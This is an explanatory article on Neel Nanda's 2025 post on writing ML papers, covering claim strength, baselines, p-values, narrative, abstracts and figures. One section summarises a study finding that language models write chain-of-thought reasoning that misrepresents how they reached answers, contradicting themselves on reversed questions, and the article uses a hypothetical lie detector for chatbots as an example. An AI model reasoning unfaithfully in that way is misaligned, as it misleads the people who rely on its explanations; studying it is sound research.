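# Neel Nanda's "Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers"

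## What the post is and whom it was written for

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) is a long blog post by Neel Nanda on how to turn a finished machine learning (ML) project into a paper. Nanda runs the team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its internal parts. Most of his experience with papers comes from that field. He published the post on 12 May 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work on AI alignment. He also put a copy on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement post.

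### Nanda and his mentees

Nanda finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020. According to his *About Me*, he tried internships at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading, decided finance was not for him, and spent the year after graduating on internships at three places that worked on AI safety, including DeepMind. He then worked on language models at Anthropic under Chris Olah, did independent research for a while, and moved to Google DeepMind. He appears to still work there. MATS's page *Neel Nanda* lists him as a Staff Research Scientist in London, and International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, a news story from 20 October 2026 about a dispute over how readable neural networks are, also places him at DeepMind.

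MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. It calls its participants scholars or, more recently, fellows. For the summer 2025 round, the closest in time to the post, MATS (2025) planned a research phase of about two months, from 16 June to 22 August. Scholars would get at least an hour a week of their mentor's time and a $12,000 stipend for the whole programme. MATS reports more than 500 researchers and more than 200 papers so far. Nanda has worked with about 60 scholars.

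In the post, Nanda refers to the people he advises only as "my mentees", without mentioning MATS. Other pages make it fairly clear that most of them are MATS scholars. His own site names his MATS stream as the main way he mentors people. In the post that opens the same series, he recommends that "my scholars" start writing up a month before a conference deadline, and in the later post he gives the same advice to "people" in general. So he seems to have taken guidance he was already giving to MATS scholars and reworded it for everyone.

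Those scholars' work also fits the post closely. Nanda described it in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* when he recruited his next group in August 2025. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a small research problem and send him a write-up. Around 32 of them join a five-week online phase, and around eight go on to 12 weeks in person, where they work in pairs. Each pair writes one interpretability paper and talks to him for an hour and a half a week. Nanda therefore supervises many people writing their first paper, and he probably wrote the post partly to avoid repeating the same advice.

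Still, he writes for a wider group. He tells readers without a mentor to get feedback from somebody anyway, and he supposes that many readers lack his freedom to ignore conference expectations. He assumes only that they have already done the research.

### Where writing comes in the research process

The post is the last of four in Nanda's sequence *How I Think About My Research Process*. The middle two cover a researcher's habits of mind and research taste, his term for good judgement about problems, experiments and results. The first, which shares the sequence's title, came out on 26 April 2025 and divides research into stages. Its subtitle names three: explore, understand, distill. These follow what he calls ideation, or choosing a problem, which can take no time if a mentor supplies one. Nanda gave Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro his old posts and a long voice memo, and he credits it as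 co-author of the first post.

Exploring means gathering information before having a definite hypothesis. A researcher might start with a loose question, such as what changes inside a language model when a company trains it to chat. They run many quick experiments, plot the results in different ways and follow up on whatever looks odd. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they are already in the next stage. They expect to have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither.

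The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is whether a chat model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that ends the user's turn. The aim is for researchers to convince themselves, but he wants them to distrust their own results, look for other explanations, check for bugs, and compare with simpler methods. They will often return to exploring because the hypothesis turns out to make no sense or an experiment gives a strange result.

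The post covers distilling, the stage at which a researcher who now believes some hypotheses has to compress them into a few claims, build a case for each, and write it all up. In *My Research Process*, the second post of the sequence, Nanda gives the goal as "concise, well-supported truth" that the researcher can pass on to others. This is hard because a researcher who has spent months with a model has seen many things that make a claim feel obvious but that an outsider hasn't seen. The standard of evidence therefore goes up just when many people think the work is done. While writing up, some find that an experiment is missing or that they had not understood their own project, and go back a stage, which Nanda regards as normal.

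He also warns against the opposite mistake of aiming for a conference paper from the first day. He thinks people who do that start to pick questions because they look good and evidence because reviewers will like it. The form of the write-up matters little to him, and a blog post will do if its evidence is strong enough.

### What a machine learning paper is

Most of his readers will still write a paper, and papers have fairly fixed parts. The authors summarise the work in a one-paragraph abstract, then use the introduction to set out the problem, what they found and why it matters. Next they explain the background a reader needs, their methods and their results, and they show the main findings in figures (graphs and diagrams). They cover earlier research on the subject in a related work section and the limits of their own work in a discussion. Any remaining material goes into appendices.

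Conferences limit the length of the main text, and Nanda assumes a limit of about nine pages. Appendices don't count toward it, so he suggests treating the main text as a highlights reel from a much longer paper. He would not spend much time polishing the appendices, because few people read them.

Machine learning conferences play the role that journals play in most sciences, and Nanda names NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as top venues. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, other researchers in the field assess it, and the organisers accept or reject it largely on their advice. This process, called peer review, is slow. According to the timeline that Joanne (2025) posted on the CSPaper forum, authors had to submit full papers to NeurIPS by 15 May 2025 and would hear the decision on 18 September. Nanda's post appeared three days before that deadline, too late for anyone to follow his advice to start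 writing a month ahead. The summer MATS scholars had it in time, since their research phase began five weeks after he published it.

Most researchers upload the paper to arXiv, a free online archive that does not require peer review, without waiting for the decision. Colleagues may read it there months before any conference accepts it. Nanda tells his mentees to spend most of a project on the best science they can do and to package it for reviewers only near the end. If the packaging made the paper worse, they can undo those changes before uploading to arXiv, since that version need not match the one they submitted.

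People submit papers to conferences mostly to help their careers. On a machine learning paper, the first author normally did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior person who supervised it. Two people who shared the main work can mark themselves as joint first authors. For somebody with no record in the field, a first-author paper at a known conference is public evidence that they can carry a project through and that strangers judged the result good enough. Nanda thinks the first one or two such papers can give a newcomer's career a meaningful boost.

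MATS treats a paper like this as a normal product of its programme. On MATS's page *Summer 2026*, the mentors of one large stream write that projects usually lead to a first-author or joint first-author paper, often after some extra months of funding and mentoring. Nanda says that all the recent scholars in his own stream had published their papers at a top conference, and that seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. It is hard to know how much the papers helped them get these jobs, because he picks about eight people from many more applicants, and some of them would have found such jobs anyway.

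### Four terms from the post

Nanda assumes readers know some technical terms. The broadest is mechanistic interpretability, which the Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology (2026) defines in a seminar notice as explaining a network's behaviour in terms of its internal components. One of Nanda's own projects is an example. Earlier researchers had trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and found, using a fairly complex tool, that its internal activity encoded the state of the board. Nanda showed that a much simpler tool could also recover the board, which helped explain how the network stores it.

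The other three terms concern evidence, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a team builds a lie detector for a chatbot, a small program that takes the chatbot's internal activity as input and estimates whether the current answer is a lie.

- A **baseline** is the existing or simpler method that the team has to beat. Here it could be a second language model that reads the conversation and guesses. If the guesses are just as accurate, nobody needs the detector.
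- An **ablation** removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. If the team cleaned its training data and also combined signals from several layers of the network, it should test the detector without the cleaning, and then without the extra layers. Perhaps only one of the two helps.
- **Red-teaming** here means deliberately looking for the mistake that would make one's own claim false. Perhaps the lies in the test set are longer than the true answers, and the detector only measures length. The team can check by testing it on lies and truths of equal length, preferably before a reviewer thinks of it.

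### The argument, and the limits Nanda puts on it

Nanda argues that research matters only if people read it, understand it and build on it, and that most readers will remember a few sentences of a paper at best, so authors should choose those sentences themselves. He wants them to reduce the project to one to three specific claims, cut whatever does not support these or move it to an appendix, and back each claim with experiments they have tried hard to find flaws in. He calls the result the narrative, a short technical story that gives the claims, the evidence for them and the reasons to care. He advises authors to expand it in steps, from bullet points to a full draft, and to spend most of their effort on the parts most people will see. They should aim to inform readers rather than persuade them, by using plain language, stating limitations openly and making no claim stronger than the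 evidence. Nanda believes that the researchers whose opinion counts will respect a paper more for this, even if it gets less attention.

Nanda bases the advice on supervising more than 20 papers and reading many others, mostly in mechanistic interpretability. He expects much of it to apply to the rest of machine learning and some of it to other fields, but says it is hard for him to tell. Supervising more than 20 papers is a lot of experience, but he had no similar set of papers written another way to compare them with, and many of the researchers he supervised had come through a demanding selection process. The advice is a practitioner's judgment from experience, and he calls it "highly opinionated" in the title.

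His field has also changed since then. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards work that is directly useful for safety. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. If anything, this makes Nanda's advice on baselines more pressing, because a researcher who builds a monitor for a deployed chatbot nearly always has a rival method to beat, while one who takes apart a toy network may not.

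The second limit is that Nanda optimised the advice for finding the truth more than for getting papers accepted, and he has a low opinion of peer review as a judge of truth. In a footnote to *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he says that writing a great paper certainly helps with acceptance too and that beginners should write the best one they can, though he finds many of the incentives in ML reviewing perverse. He is not sure whether admitting limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish. This leaves a gap for readers whose next job depends on an acceptance, as he more or less concedes when he calls his own position fortunate.

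He also sets aside whether papers are a good way to communicate research, saying that there are many reasonable objections and the post is long enough already. The one objection he does raise is that the usual structure rewards whatever researchers can defend rigorously, so papers tend to lose tacit knowledge, such as the steps that finally made an experiment work, a point the researchers misunderstood for months, or a hunch about the big picture that they cannot fully justify. Nanda finds this a real shame and would put such things in a first appendix or an accompanying blog post.

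Nanda does not claim to follow his own advice, "especially in blog posts". He calls it an attempt to describe an ideal and to help others do better than he does. He admits that he finds writing academic papers pretty frustrating.

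## Building a paper on one to three well-tested claims

If a paper includes every result of a project, readers will forget most of them, and the authors can't control which ones they remember. Nanda warns in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that readers may forget the most important part, so he tells authors to leave things out on purpose.

Research on memory strengthens his case. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, cites a large literature showing that people understand and remember a text better when it has a familiar story structure. She also describes Frederic Bartlett's finding that people's memory of a story shifts over time towards what they already believed. If that holds for papers, readers left to choose what to remember will tend to keep whatever agreed with their beliefs and forget a surprising result. Some readers will give up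 before they finish the paper. The neuroscientist Joshua Sanes recalls in *Tell me a story* (2019) that he gave up on an article in his own field because it read like a lightly edited lab notebook.

Nanda suggests finding the claims by showing the results to someone and asking which ones interest them most. A paper can make just one important claim if the evidence is strong enough. If it makes two or three claims, they should share a theme.

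### How strong a claim to make

Nanda lists five strengths of claim, which the table applies to the lie detector from the previous section. He specifies the evidence needed only for an existence proof, and otherwise says that stronger claims need more evidence, so most of the right-hand column follows from the wording of each claim.

| Strength | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | "We found a chatbot whose lies a detector can catch." | One example, if it is trustworthy |
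| Hedged | "There is suggestive evidence that the detector responds to lying." | Results that favour the claim, with the remaining explanations stated openly |
| Narrow | "This is the best method for short factual answers, if false alarms are costly." | A comparison with strong rivals in exactly that setting |
| Systematic | "The detector generally works on chatbots." | Tests on many chatbots and many kinds of lie |
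| Guarantee | "The detector always works." | Something close to a proof |

Nanda includes guarantees only for completeness and has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. Stronger claims make papers more interesting, which tempts authors to overclaim.

### What makes a claim new

Reviewers expect a paper to be novel. Nanda thinks the usual idea of novelty rewards shininess, and he proposes asking instead whether the results should change the probabilities a reader assigns to things they care about.

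Information theory roughly illustrates his point. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a standard method will work on a standard problem. A paper showing that it works gives them about 0.07 bits of information, compared with one bit from a fair coin toss. A failure would in principle give them over four bits. But projects also fail because the researchers were incompetent or unlucky, as Nanda points out, so a reader who knows nothing about the team can't conclude much from a failure. By this measure, a careful replication of a shaky result is informative, and so is a failed replication of a popular paper. He admits that many reviewers disagree.

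His Othello project shows how small the new part can be. The simpler tool he used was a linear probe, a small trained program that can only take weighted sums of a network's internal activity. The earlier team had already found the board, so his result gave readers no reason to become more confident that the network tracked it. It should have made them more confident in the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store such information in a simple form. Nanda says he had to be careful not to take credit for the earlier team's finding, and he advises authors to state in the introduction exactly which part is theirs.

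### Standards of evidence

Nanda thinks a good experiment gives different results depending on which explanation is true. Testing the lie detector that might only measure length on ten more datasets of long lies and short truths would not show whether it responds to lying or to length, however good the scores. He would rather see one experiment that is hard to argue with than many mediocre ones, and he suggests using the end of a project to run the decisive experiment that nobody could have designed at the start.

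When a result is surprising, Nanda tries to re-implement the key experiment from scratch or reach the same conclusion by another route. He recommends that authors check at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning in the paper, and ideally all of them.

Baselines need as much care as the new method. A team that reports "decent" results has shown only that its technique works, not whether anyone should use it. The team should compare it with the strongest available baseline, properly tuned and prompted. Nanda warns that people naturally put more effort into their own technique. He also recommends ablations that remove one part of a method at a time, but he doesn't mention that if two parts do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless.

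Individual examples can be cherry-picked, so Nanda asks authors to include randomly chosen examples alongside the striking ones, unless the claim is only an existence proof. He also asks them to keep track of which results they had seen before they formed a hypothesis, because a successful prediction is more impressive than an explanation fitted afterwards. He values several different lines of evidence, and judges how different two experiments are by how well he could have predicted one result from the other.

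A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and many fields accept anything below .05. Nanda recommends a stricter threshold, and for exploratory work he would doubt anything that isn't below .001. He bases this advice on evidence from psychology, quoting figures from Gordon and colleagues (2021) on 103 attempts to replicate findings in that field. Findings with p of .005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and those between .005 and .05 only 28% of the time.

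A calculation shows why marginal results do so badly. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the .05 level will produce a p-value of .005 or less about 50% of the time if the effect is real and 0.5% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 100 to 1. For p-values between .005 and .05, the figures are about 30% and 4.5%, a ratio of less than 7 to 1. That is weak evidence for an effect if most of the ideas people test are wrong.

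That arithmetic is the same in machine learning, but the percentages from psychology probably don't transfer. Nanda says such tests are fairly rare in the field. Machine learning researchers can often rerun an experiment easily with new random seeds, which psychologists with human subjects can't do. But they can also try many settings and report the best one, which is as misleading as picking the best of many statistical tests. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how machine learning authors word their claims, cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues that found that variation from data sampling and tuning is often as large as the improvements papers report. So Nanda's suspicion of marginal results is well justified in machine learning too, and the practical equivalent of a strict p-value is to repeat the experiment and report how much the results vary.

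### His own example: the grokking paper

Nanda uses one of his own papers as an example. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a small network memorises its training data, does badly on new cases for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. They trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon got those right, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the others right.

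Their first claim was that they had fully worked out how this network adds. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The network places each input on a circle. For an input a, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines the two inputs with school trigonometry, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
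4. It repeats this for five values of k and adds the results. With only one value, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

The team had several kinds of evidence. They could rebuild the weights that turn neuron activity into outputs from ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each k, with an error below 0.55%. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the real outputs with the formula's reduced the test error. A regular pattern in the weights could still be a by-product that the network never uses, so the team also ran ablations. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, and slightly better than before when the team removed all the others.

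The second claim was that this circuit forms gradually, well before the sudden jump. To watch it form, the team measured the network's error with only the key frequencies kept and with only the key frequencies removed. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump. The team concluded that the network first memorises, then builds the circuit, and then loses the memorised answers because training penalises large weights. The jump happens during this last stage.

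Nanda says this paper was more like two, one on reverse engineering and one on how circuits form, which the team had to fit into one page limit. Few readers had seen a network reverse-engineered this way, so the team also had to explain what that meant and why anyone should believe it. The two claims belong together because nobody can track a circuit before knowing what it looks like, but this dependence is also a limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive measures for tracking circuits from the finished network and then apply them to earlier snapshots, which makes it easier to explain a jump than to forecast one.

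The result has held up well, and the same review still describes it in much the same terms. The review also reports that Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. Their explanation predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise, and experiments then confirmed both. By Nanda's standards this is among the strongest kinds of evidence, because the predictions were made before the experiments.

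### The objection to storytelling

Other scientists were arguing about "narrative" long before Nanda used the word. In *Storytelling*, a column in *Nature Methods*, Krzywinski and Cairo (2013) told scientists to build their figures like stories, leave out detail that doesn't advance the plot, and resist the urge to show all their data. They called it risky to invite readers to draw their own conclusions.

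Katz (2013), in *Against storytelling of scientific results*, objected three months later that great storytellers embellish and hide things. He wrote that nearly every experiment in biology allows several interpretations, and that authors committed to a story move data that don't fit it into a supplement, even though people following up the work often need those data. He also thought it circular for labs to choose experiments by asking what the story needs, because they are then deciding what they would like to find before they have found it.

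Krzywinski and Cairo published a reply on the next page. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* (Kozlov and Stuart, 2024) revisits the dispute. Years later, in *BD Genomics stereoscopic art exhibit*, Krzywinski still argued that scientists need stories to sort their observations and form hypotheses. Poldrack (2015) took a middle position, arguing that a good story can hide bad science but doesn't imply it.

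Katz and Nanda disagree less than their different terms suggest. Katz wants scientists to talk about models and the evidence for them, with varying degrees of certainty, which is nearly Nanda's definition of a narrative. Nanda also says that one of the main dangers of his framing is the temptation to ignore contradictory results. But he tells authors to move whatever doesn't support their claims into appendices that hardly anyone reads, which is the habit Katz complains about. Sanes, who supports storytelling, has a rule that would resolve most of this disagreement. He says that authors may leave out results that distract, but must present any result that calls their conclusions into question. Nanda's advice would be safer if it stated that rule explicitly.

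Another danger is inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as if it had come first. Psychologists call this HARKing, and Bishop thinks it is widespread, partly because the hypothesis is then sure to fit the results. Sanes's advice to start from the answer and then work out what the question should have been comes uncomfortably close to it. Hodgkinson's *Resisting the siren song of storytelling in science*, written for the UK Research Integrity Office, recommends starting with the research question and the methods instead, and declaring any theory that came later. Nanda's habit of tracking what was predicted in advance also guards against HARKing, provided authors report it.

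Contrary results do go unpublished. Bishop reproduces an analysis which found that researchers published nearly all the positive antidepressant trials but only about half of those that found no effect. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from a preference for stories, since journals and funders also prefer positive results.

### When a prediction comes true for the wrong reason

In Nanda's most worrying example, nobody hid anything. After the grokking paper, he co-wrote *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), on networks that learn to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Given any two of the 120 reorderings of five objects, the network has to output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other.

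Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. This is called a representation, and the rotations in the grokking paper are a simple case. Nanda therefore expected the network to multiply these matrices. He came up with the algorithm before the team had its key evidence, and when the evidence fitted, he felt very confident.

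In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put object 1 in position 5. When a typical neuron fires, the answer cannot be in its set. Checks on the 25 combinations of object and position are together enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. The team noticed this by examining the neurons' values before the network sets negative numbers to zero. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. They then tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments. Nanda accepts that the right explanation was different from his.

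The first team's evidence looked strong. For one network trained on five objects, *A Toy Model of Universality* lists two key representations. They accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the input and output weights, and removing everything else lowered the error. Much the same tests had worked in the grokking paper. But a network that only checks positions would pass them too, because the sets "object i is in position j" can be written almost entirely in terms of one of those representations. One result did look weak, since the proposed formula explained 59% of the variation in that network's outputs, against 95% to 99% for networks that did modular addition. That gap was probably the result to investigate further.

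Red-teaming works well against problems somebody can name, such as a bug, a noisy result, a weak baseline or a known rival explanation. It is much worse at finding an explanation nobody on the team has thought of, particularly when it predicts the same results. Nanda more or less accepts this. He tells authors to think hard about alternatives they might have missed, ask other people, and at some point move on.

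Asking other people is probably the most useful part, because people are poor critics of ideas they already believe. Bishop describes leaving a study out of her talks for a year or two because it contradicted her view of language disorders, even though she had collaborated with its authors. A separate team doesn't have that attachment, but it needs enough detail to repeat the work. Stander and colleagues could copy the original architecture exactly, but still needed extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations differed. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) has since reused their set-up.

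A more modest claim would also have helped. The later work is fairly consistent with the claim that the network uses these representations, but not with the claim that it multiplies these matrices. Authors can't test against an explanation they haven't imagined, but they can limit their claim to the distinctions their experiments tested.

### How common overclaiming is

Machine learning researchers have complained about this for years. In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that authors often passed off speculation as explanation and failed to identify which change had produced an improvement.

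Oh has since put numbers on one common claim, that a model is "state of the art", or the best so far. At major conferences, often more than 30% of accepted papers say this in their abstracts. The usual basis is a higher average score across a set of tasks, so Oh took ten public benchmarks, compared up to 20 of the top models on each in pairs, and asked three things about the model with the better average:

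- Is its lead more than a fifth of the typical variation in that lead from task to task?
- Does it win on more than 60% of the tasks?
- Does it stay ahead unless one removes more than a fifth of the tasks?

In more than half of the comparisons, the answer to at least one question was no. On a version of MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim a record. Using more subjects didn't help.

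Oh tested pairs of models on leaderboards, where many neighbours are nearly tied, and didn't check the claims in individual papers, so these figures don't mean that half of all such papers overclaim. A model can also be worth using without passing all three tests. The study does show that a better average, which is often all the evidence there is, supports much less than the phrase suggests. Authors could fix this without new experiments by writing "the highest average score on this benchmark", which is one of Nanda's narrow claims. Oh doubts that many will do so unless conferences ask them to.

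## Writing the paper, and why the opening parts get most of the time

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda advises authors to write a very short version of the paper once they have claims they trust, and then expand it.

### From bullet points to a draft

To compress a project, authors can describe it aloud to someone, plan a talk about it, or give their notes to a language model and ask for the key points. After each attempt, they ask what is missing or misleading and what they could drop. They should end up with one to three claims, a brief reason why each one matters, and ideally one to three key experiments per claim.

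Then they look for flaws in their argument. Nanda's most useful question here is whether the evidence could be true and the claim still false, as with the lie detector that only measured length. He also advises authors to write down how readers might misunderstand the work or conclude too much from it, which gives them a start on the limitations section.

The expansion goes in steps:

1. Outline the introduction in bullet points: what exactly the claims are, which parts are new, why they matter and roughly why they are true.
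2. Outline the whole paper in the same way, with enough about the experiments to convince a sceptical reader. Cut any part if nothing would go wrong without it.
3. Collect the key results, draft the figures, and check that they support the claims.
4. Write everything out in prose, with full technical detail.
5. Edit the draft repeatedly.

These steps leave out the abstract, though in the summary at the top of the post, writing it comes first. This probably makes little difference, because an early abstract is roughly the bullet points written as sentences.

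Nanda wants authors to get feedback at every stage. He finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose, and authors lose less work if someone finds a flaw in a bullet point than in a finished section. People without a mentor can swap drafts with someone else who is writing a paper. *Ten simple rules for structuring papers* (Mensh and Kording, 2017) also recommends an outline, with one informal sentence for each planned paragraph, so that authors don't polish paragraphs they will later delete.

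### Why authors need outside readers

Authors struggle to explain what months of work have made obvious to them, a difficulty Nanda calls the "illusion of transparency". Someone reading the abstract may not know what kind of machine learning paper it belongs to, and may misread the whole paper if they guess wrong. Rereading doesn't help the authors much, because they can't forget what they know. Mensh and Kording similarly say that the world's leading expert on a piece of work is also the person least qualified to judge how it reads to a newcomer.

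Asking an outside reader whether the text is clear isn't enough. In *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding*, Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues (2021) gave 170 science students abstracts in four versions, from very hard to very easy, with the same content. The students rated how confident they were that they had understood, and answered multiple-choice questions about the purpose and main message of the research. From the hardest version to the easiest, their confidence rose from 49 to 55, 58 and 62 out of 100, but their share of correct answers fell from 48% to 41% and 39% before rising to 58%.

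Students who read the second-easiest version felt surer than those who read the hardest, but did worse. Only the easiest version seems to have helped them understand, and it was very different from the hardest: it had 110 words and no acronyms, while the hardest had 230 words and 15 acronyms. The overall trend favoured clear writing, but with a p-value of .027, which Nanda would call marginal. A better test is to ask the listener to repeat the project back, which he mentions only as a bonus.

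### What goes into an abstract

Nanda gives an almost sentence-by-sentence plan for the abstract. He illustrates it with a 2024 paper on refusals in language models, but it also fits *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which he co-wrote and whose main figure he praises in the post. In it, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues studied the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought. They call this reasoning unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached the answer. The table matches Nanda's plan to the abstract of the 2026 conference version. Nanda did not make this comparison himself.

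| Nanda's plan | The chain-of-thought abstract |
|---|---|
| Open with something uncontroversial that shows which part of the field this is | Studies have found that models often leave out of their reasoning a bias that someone planted in the prompt |
| Show that something is unknown or needed | No separate sentence; the next one implies that ordinary prompts were the gap |
| State the main contribution | Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on naturally worded prompts with no planted bias |
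| Clarify it if necessary | Models that get the questions "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately sometimes argue for Yes both times, or No both times |
| Give key evidence or further claims, one idea per sentence, with a concrete number if possible | Preliminary evidence that a leaning towards Yes or No causes this; rates of up to 13%; a second kind of unfaithfulness, in hard maths problems |
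| Close with why it matters and how strong the evidence is | Written reasoning is useful but incomplete, so people should be careful with it where safety is at stake |

The sentence about X and Y is probably the best, because anybody can see the contradiction without knowing what "unfaithful" means. The opening is harder to read because it has 38 words and defines a technical term in brackets, whereas Nanda's sample opening has ten words.

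Nanda accepts that an abstract will lose nuance, and this one does. Arcuschin and colleagues tested each model on 4,834 pairs of questions. GPT-4o-mini, the worst model they tested, failed on 13% of them, and the next worst failed on 7.4%. They write that no model was entirely faithful, but the best failed on only two pairs. When they collected more answers from the eight most faithful models, about a quarter of the failures disappeared on average. "Up to 13%" is accurate, but a reader who stops at the abstract may well remember 13% as the typical rate.

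### What goes into an introduction

Nanda treats the introduction as a longer abstract. The first paragraph covers the topic, the main question and why it matters, and the next covers what people already know and which established techniques the paper relies on. Authors then state their main claim in detail and give the strongest evidence for it, and do the same for any other claims. They end with a paragraph on what readers should now believe or do differently, and a bulleted list of contributions that lets hurried readers decide whether they are impressed. Nanda tells authors not to worry about repeating themselves or spoiling the ending, since people often need to meet a complex idea several times in different words.

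Mensh and Kording would summarise the results later than Nanda does, in the last paragraph of the introduction. They want each earlier paragraph to narrow down what is unknown, for instance from how cells specialise, to how one type of cell does, to whether a particular gene triggers it. They argue that anyone who has got past the abstract is patient enough for this. Nanda assumes that many people will stop partway through the introduction, and if so, his order is safer.

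Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a page from David Bau's university course on interpretability, also suggests explaining the main idea early with a toy example, such as a single prompt. A good first figure can do this.

### Figures and captions

Before plotting a figure, authors should decide what they want a reader to take away from it and how it supports one of their claims. Nanda warns against just putting the numbers into standard plotting software. If one line on a graph matters most, authors can draw it dark and the others faint. Axis labels have to be large enough to read. On a heatmap, zero should be white, so that stronger colour always means a larger value. Authors should also avoid relying on the difference between red and green, which Nanda says 4% of people can't easily tell apart.

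The first figure deserves the most effort. It can combine several key graphs or be a diagram of the main idea, good enough to catch somebody's eye on social media. In the 2026 version of the chain-of-thought paper, the first figure shows Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answering two questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasons about hemispheres and correctly answers No. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answers No again, with the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

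Nanda thinks a reader should ideally understand everything from a figure and its caption alone, though he calls this ambitious. Arcuschin and colleagues come close with a caption that explains why the answers conflict and reports that the model answered No to the river question 198 times out of 200, and to the reversed one 126 times. Without those counts, a reader could easily suspect that the authors had picked one odd answer. Mensh and Kording add that a figure's title should state the conclusion, so "Models contradict themselves on reversed questions" would be better than "Main results".

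### The rule about time

Nanda advises authors to spend about the same amount of time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else put together. He reasons that many people read the abstract briefly and a few read the whole paper slowly, so that the number of readers multiplied by the time each one spends is about equal for the four parts. These invented numbers show how that could happen:

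| Part | Readers | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Introduction | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Figures | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |

A team with 80 hours for writing would then spend 20 on each part. If the abstract has 200 words and everything else has 5,000, that is six minutes per word for the abstract and about 14 seconds per word for the rest. By the same logic, the title should get an equal share, since 12,000 people who glance at it for five seconds each also spend 1,000 minutes in total. Nanda says in a footnote that he hasn't found a productive way to spend 20% of his time on a title.

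Nanda says he is "only half joking" about the rule, and it seems reasonable to take it only partly seriously. Mensh and Kording gave nearly the same advice eight years earlier, arguing that far more people see the title, abstract and figures than the rest. But neither they nor Nanda give data on how readers divide their time.

Even if the totals were equal, authors would still need to know how much another hour of work improves each part. Splitting the hours equally is best if doubling the time spent on any part always improves it by the same amount per minute of reading. That may be roughly true at first. But if a 200-word abstract is nearly as good as it can be after six hours, the other 14 would do more good in a methods section that doesn't explain how the team chose its settings. However, the abstract also affects how many people read the rest of the paper, which the totals leave out.

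The rule also counts every reader's minute equally. Bau Lab describes a similar pyramid, with many people glancing at the title and few reading every word, but calls those few "your most important ones" because they include the reviewers. Suppose the 25 people in the invented example who read everything each count five times as much as anyone else. The abstract then gets 1,100 weighted minutes, the introduction 1,500, the figures 1,400 and the rest of the paper 5,000, so the rule would then give the rest more than half of the writing time. A beginner who needs an acceptance, or anyone who hopes others will build on the method, should probably shift time toward the rest of the paper.

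### Whether clear writing pays off

Machine learning papers have become harder to read, at least by the usual formulas. Rangarajan and Krishnan (*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, 2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers. They used Flesch Reading Ease, which gives higher scores to text with shorter sentences and words. The average abstract fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, on a scale where 100 is easiest. Papers in the most cited tenth for their year scored 20.8, compared with 18.7 for those in the least cited tenth.

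That gap is small, about one word fewer per sentence and slightly shorter words, and three of the 15 measures in the comparison showed the opposite. It is also only a correlation. Well-known labs may both get more citations for their name and have more colleagues to edit their drafts. The formulas don't measure whether anyone understands the text. When Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the same abstracts, the ratings showed no decline.

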